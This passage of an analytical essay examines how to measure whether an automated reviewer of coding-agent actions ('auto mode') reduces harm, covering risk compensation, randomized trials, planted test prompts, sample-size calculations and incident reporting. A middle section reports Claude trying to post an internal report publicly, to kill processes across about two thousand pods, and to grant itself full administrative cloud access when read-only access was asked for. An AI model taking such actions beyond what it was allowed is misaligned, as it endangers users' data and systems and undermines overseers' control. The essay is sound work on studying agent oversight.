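Longer sessions also complicate the comparison, because a session with nine times as many actions can be more likely to include serious harm even if each action is safer. So harm per session, per action and per pull request can move in different directions. The most useful figure for a team is probably harm per unit of finished work.

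The additional work may also get less supervision. When Anthropic examined agents that its customers had built, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. This is partly because nobody can approve every step of a task with thousands of steps.

### Do people use up the added safety?

People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, describes it as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in 1975, but *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the idea from HIV research, notes that later work proved his results wrong. Peltzman had concluded that seat belts encouraged reckless driving. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his assistant had estimated how many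 people would have died without belts and could not find any benefit from requiring them.

A field trial in Munich, reported in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, gives better evidence. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which had shown clear safety advantages in tests. The two groups had similar crash rates overall. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

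Other studies of the same technology have reached different conclusions. Researchers who followed drivers in Washington state for five years concluded that changes in behaviour had cancelled the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes, according to Purdue News. But NHTSA, the US road safety agency, measured vehicle speeds and found no sign that drivers had adapted to anti-lock brakes.

Studies outside driving are also mixed on whether protection leads people to take more risks. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites studies in which men, but not women, cycled faster with a helmet, and a meta-analysis in which helmets still reduced injuries. Male circumcision lowers men's risk of catching HIV, but researchers feared it would lead to riskier sex. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* reports that a pooled analysis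 of trials and cohort studies found no such effect for at least two years, although some other studies found possible signs of one.

Critics are right that people rarely cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure. But auto mode is less like a seat belt than like a system that takes over part of the driving, because it removes a task that used to require attention. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, 40 drivers were more likely to speed with adaptive cruise control on (95%) than when driving manually (77%). Drivers chose when to switch it on and may have done so more often on open roads, which could explain some of the difference. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes drivers who checked their phones or ate more often while using Volvo's system, and some did so increasingly over the month.

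With agents, inattention to prompts may not matter much, since people catch few dangerous commands anyway. It would matter more if people gave the agent riskier work or wider access, but nobody has published data on whether auto mode leads them to do so. Less supervision can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

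### Three incidents that auto mode averted

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. The case that blocking prevented real harm is strongest for Claude's attempt to publish a report on a public code-sharing site, although how much harm it prevented depends on what the report contained. The case is weaker for the attempt to kill processes across about two thousand pods.

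In the third incident, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The role would have done damage only if someone misused it, stole it or made a mistake with it, and an administrator might have removed it first. But such access can go unnoticed for years. If there were a 1% chance that it would lead to a loss of $1 million, blocking it would have saved $10,000 on average.

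All three cases are evidence that auto mode is better than no check, but they are weaker evidence that it is better than manual approval. An engineer asked to approve a public upload of an internal report, for example, might well have refused.

Anthropic also chose which incidents to describe. It could learn more by picking 100 blocked actions at random and asking engineers outside the product team what each would have done if it had run. If they judged that 30 would have caused harm, the true share of harmful actions among all blocked actions would probably be between 22% and 40%.

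### Assigning the mode at random

Random assignment would prevent users from sorting risky work into one mode. Claude Code could start each new session in manual or auto mode at random. The analysis should count each session under its assigned mode, even if the user changes mode partway through. Otherwise, users who switch to manual approval for a risky step would reintroduce the selection problem.

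Assigning modes session by session would measure risk compensation poorly, because people whose mode keeps changing have little chance to form new habits. It would be better to assign each team one mode for several months. Wu and colleagues also recommend that teams agree on permissions together, which makes the team a natural unit of assignment.

Such a trial is ethical only if there is real doubt about which mode is safer. Anthropic could defend assigning people to either of two modes it already offers, but not to a mode with no checks at all. Participants can't consent on behalf of customers whose data their agents can reach, so the trial should leave out the most sensitive systems. It should also stop early if one group suffers clearly more harm.

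Staggered introduction raises fewer objections, because every team eventually gets the new safeguard and only the starting date is random. Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, making it the default on individual and Team plans in August 2026, with Enterprise customers to follow later. If Anthropic had chosen each organisation's starting date at random, the rollout would also have been a trial. Researchers would have to compare teams on the same dates, since models and tasks change from month to month. Some teams would also wait longer for a safeguard that may protect them, so the delay should be short.

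### Planted actions and silent verdicts

A company could also measure the miss rate directly by planting harmless test actions in real work. Users would occasionally see an approval prompt for a dangerous command, but the command wouldn't run even if they approved it. This would correct a major weakness of the experiment with paid testers, who had nothing of their own at risk.

Planted prompts deceive people and take up their time. Users should agree in advance to receive some and learn afterwards which ones were tests, and employers should not see individual results. The number must also stay small, because a user who expects tests may approve a real deletion, assuming it is another test. Tests of a model reviewer don't have this problem, since testers can insert test actions into recorded sessions, as Apollo did.

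Logging a reviewer's verdicts without enforcing them would show what happens after the actions it would have blocked. Trębacz and colleagues did something similar when they ran Codex's reviewer on requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them, but this doesn't show whether the reviewer or the staff were right about the rest. Finding out would require checking what those actions did.

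Letting an action run after a reviewer has identified it as dangerous would be hard to justify unless the harness can reverse everything the action does. This design therefore suits deletions in a sandbox that keeps copies of the files, but it cannot measure how many leaks a reviewer prevents, because a leak cannot be undone.

A milder version keeps manual approval while the reviewer records its verdicts in the background. Nobody loses protection, and researchers can see which approved actions the reviewer would have stopped. The company should still set a threshold above which the reviewer warns the user, because withholding a warning about a likely disaster would be indefensible.

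Whatever the design, the people or models grading outcomes should not know which mode was in use. This is difficult with full session records, because they contain approval prompts or blocks. Graders could instead compare the state of files and databases before and after the session. Privacy limits how far people can check this work. For example, Anthropic wrote in its February study of agents that privacy prevented it from manually inspecting the underlying data. A trial could ask some participants to let people read their sessions, but those who agree may not be typical.

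### Nearly half a million sessions per group

Serious harm is rare, so even a well-designed trial needs a great deal of data. Suppose manual approval leads to one serious harm per 10,000 sessions and auto mode halves this. The number of sessions needed in each group is about:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²**

Here p1 and p2 are the rates of serious harm in the two groups, 0.0001 and 0.00005. The value 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference when there is none at the usual 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real halving of the rate. The first factor is about 7.85 and the rest comes to 60,000, so each group needs about 470,000 sessions. We would expect only about 70 serious harms in the whole trial, 47 in one group and 24 in the other.

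If auto mode's real effect were as large as the gap in Anthropic's production data, a trial would need about 280,000 sessions per group to detect it. Assigning whole teams instead of individual sessions would require more, because some teams do much riskier work than others. If each team ran 10,000 sessions and the standard deviation of the teams' harm rates equalled the average rate, detecting a halving of the harm rate would take about 86 teams (860,000 sessions) per group instead of 47.

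These numbers are large, but a big company could reach them. One of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. Martin Emde, who works on AI tools at Gusto, started 2,425 sessions between December and early August, or about 300 a month. At that rate, 3,100 people would produce the 940,000 sessions needed for both groups in a month.

Finding the harm could be harder than running the sessions. Reviewing 940,000 sessions at five minutes each would take one person nearly 40 years of full-time work, so models would have to do most of the screening. If the models found only half of the serious harm in each group, the trial would need twice as many sessions.

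### Using milder harm as a substitute

Trials can be much smaller if they measure more common outcomes. If 1% of sessions contained a deletion that the user later reversed, and a safeguard cut this to 0.5%, about 4,700 sessions per group would be enough to detect the difference. Trials could also count unrequested changes outside the project folder and attempts to use credentials that the user had not offered. Researchers should choose the outcomes before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick whichever one improved.

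The risk is that the milder outcome improves while serious harm does not. Anti-lock brakes performed well on test tracks, but taxi drivers in Munich who had them crashed about as often as those without them. For agents, the milder outcome could even worsen while serious harm falls. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review, so it may lead to more small mistakes that users have to reverse, while preventing leaks. A trial that counted only reversed edits would then make auto mode look harmful.

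A good substitute outcome should share a cause with the serious harm it stands in for. Using an unauthorised credential to read a harmless test file can reasonably stand in for using one to delete a database, because the same rule or reviewer should stop both. An accidental formatting change is a poor substitute because it has a different cause. Researchers could check a substitute by testing whether the safeguards that reduce it also reduce serious harm, but this requires several large trials that measure both.

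### Incident reports and their denominators

Companies currently choose most of the incidents they describe. Laws that required them to report every serious incident, including those that a safeguard missed, would give a much more complete count. A law that covered only catastrophes would leave out losses such as PocketOS's bookings. The most useful reports would state the model version, the permission mode, what the agent could access and whether anyone recovered the loss.

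But counts alone can be misleading. Suppose two companies file reports for the same year, and all their incidents happened in sessions with access to live systems. The numbers are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 40 | 10 |
| All sessions | 8,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 5 | 10 |
| Sessions with access to live systems | 400,000 | 500,000 |
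| Incidents per million such sessions | 100 | 20 |

Company A has four times as many incidents as Company B, but B has twice as many per session. Among sessions where serious harm was possible, A's incident rate is five times B's. A regulator who had only the incident counts in the first row could not tell whether A had worse safeguards or just more users.

Companies can already produce some of these denominators. Anthropic, for example, classified 998,481 tool calls by risk and reversibility. But when customers build their own agents on its models, Anthropic cannot reliably group requests into sessions or tell real actions from tests, so those customers would have to supply the number of sessions.

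The number of reports also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents. A company that installs a better monitor may report twice as many the next year without having become less safe. A regulator could distinguish better detection from greater harm by requiring companies to run the same checks each year on a random sample of sessions with no reported problems.
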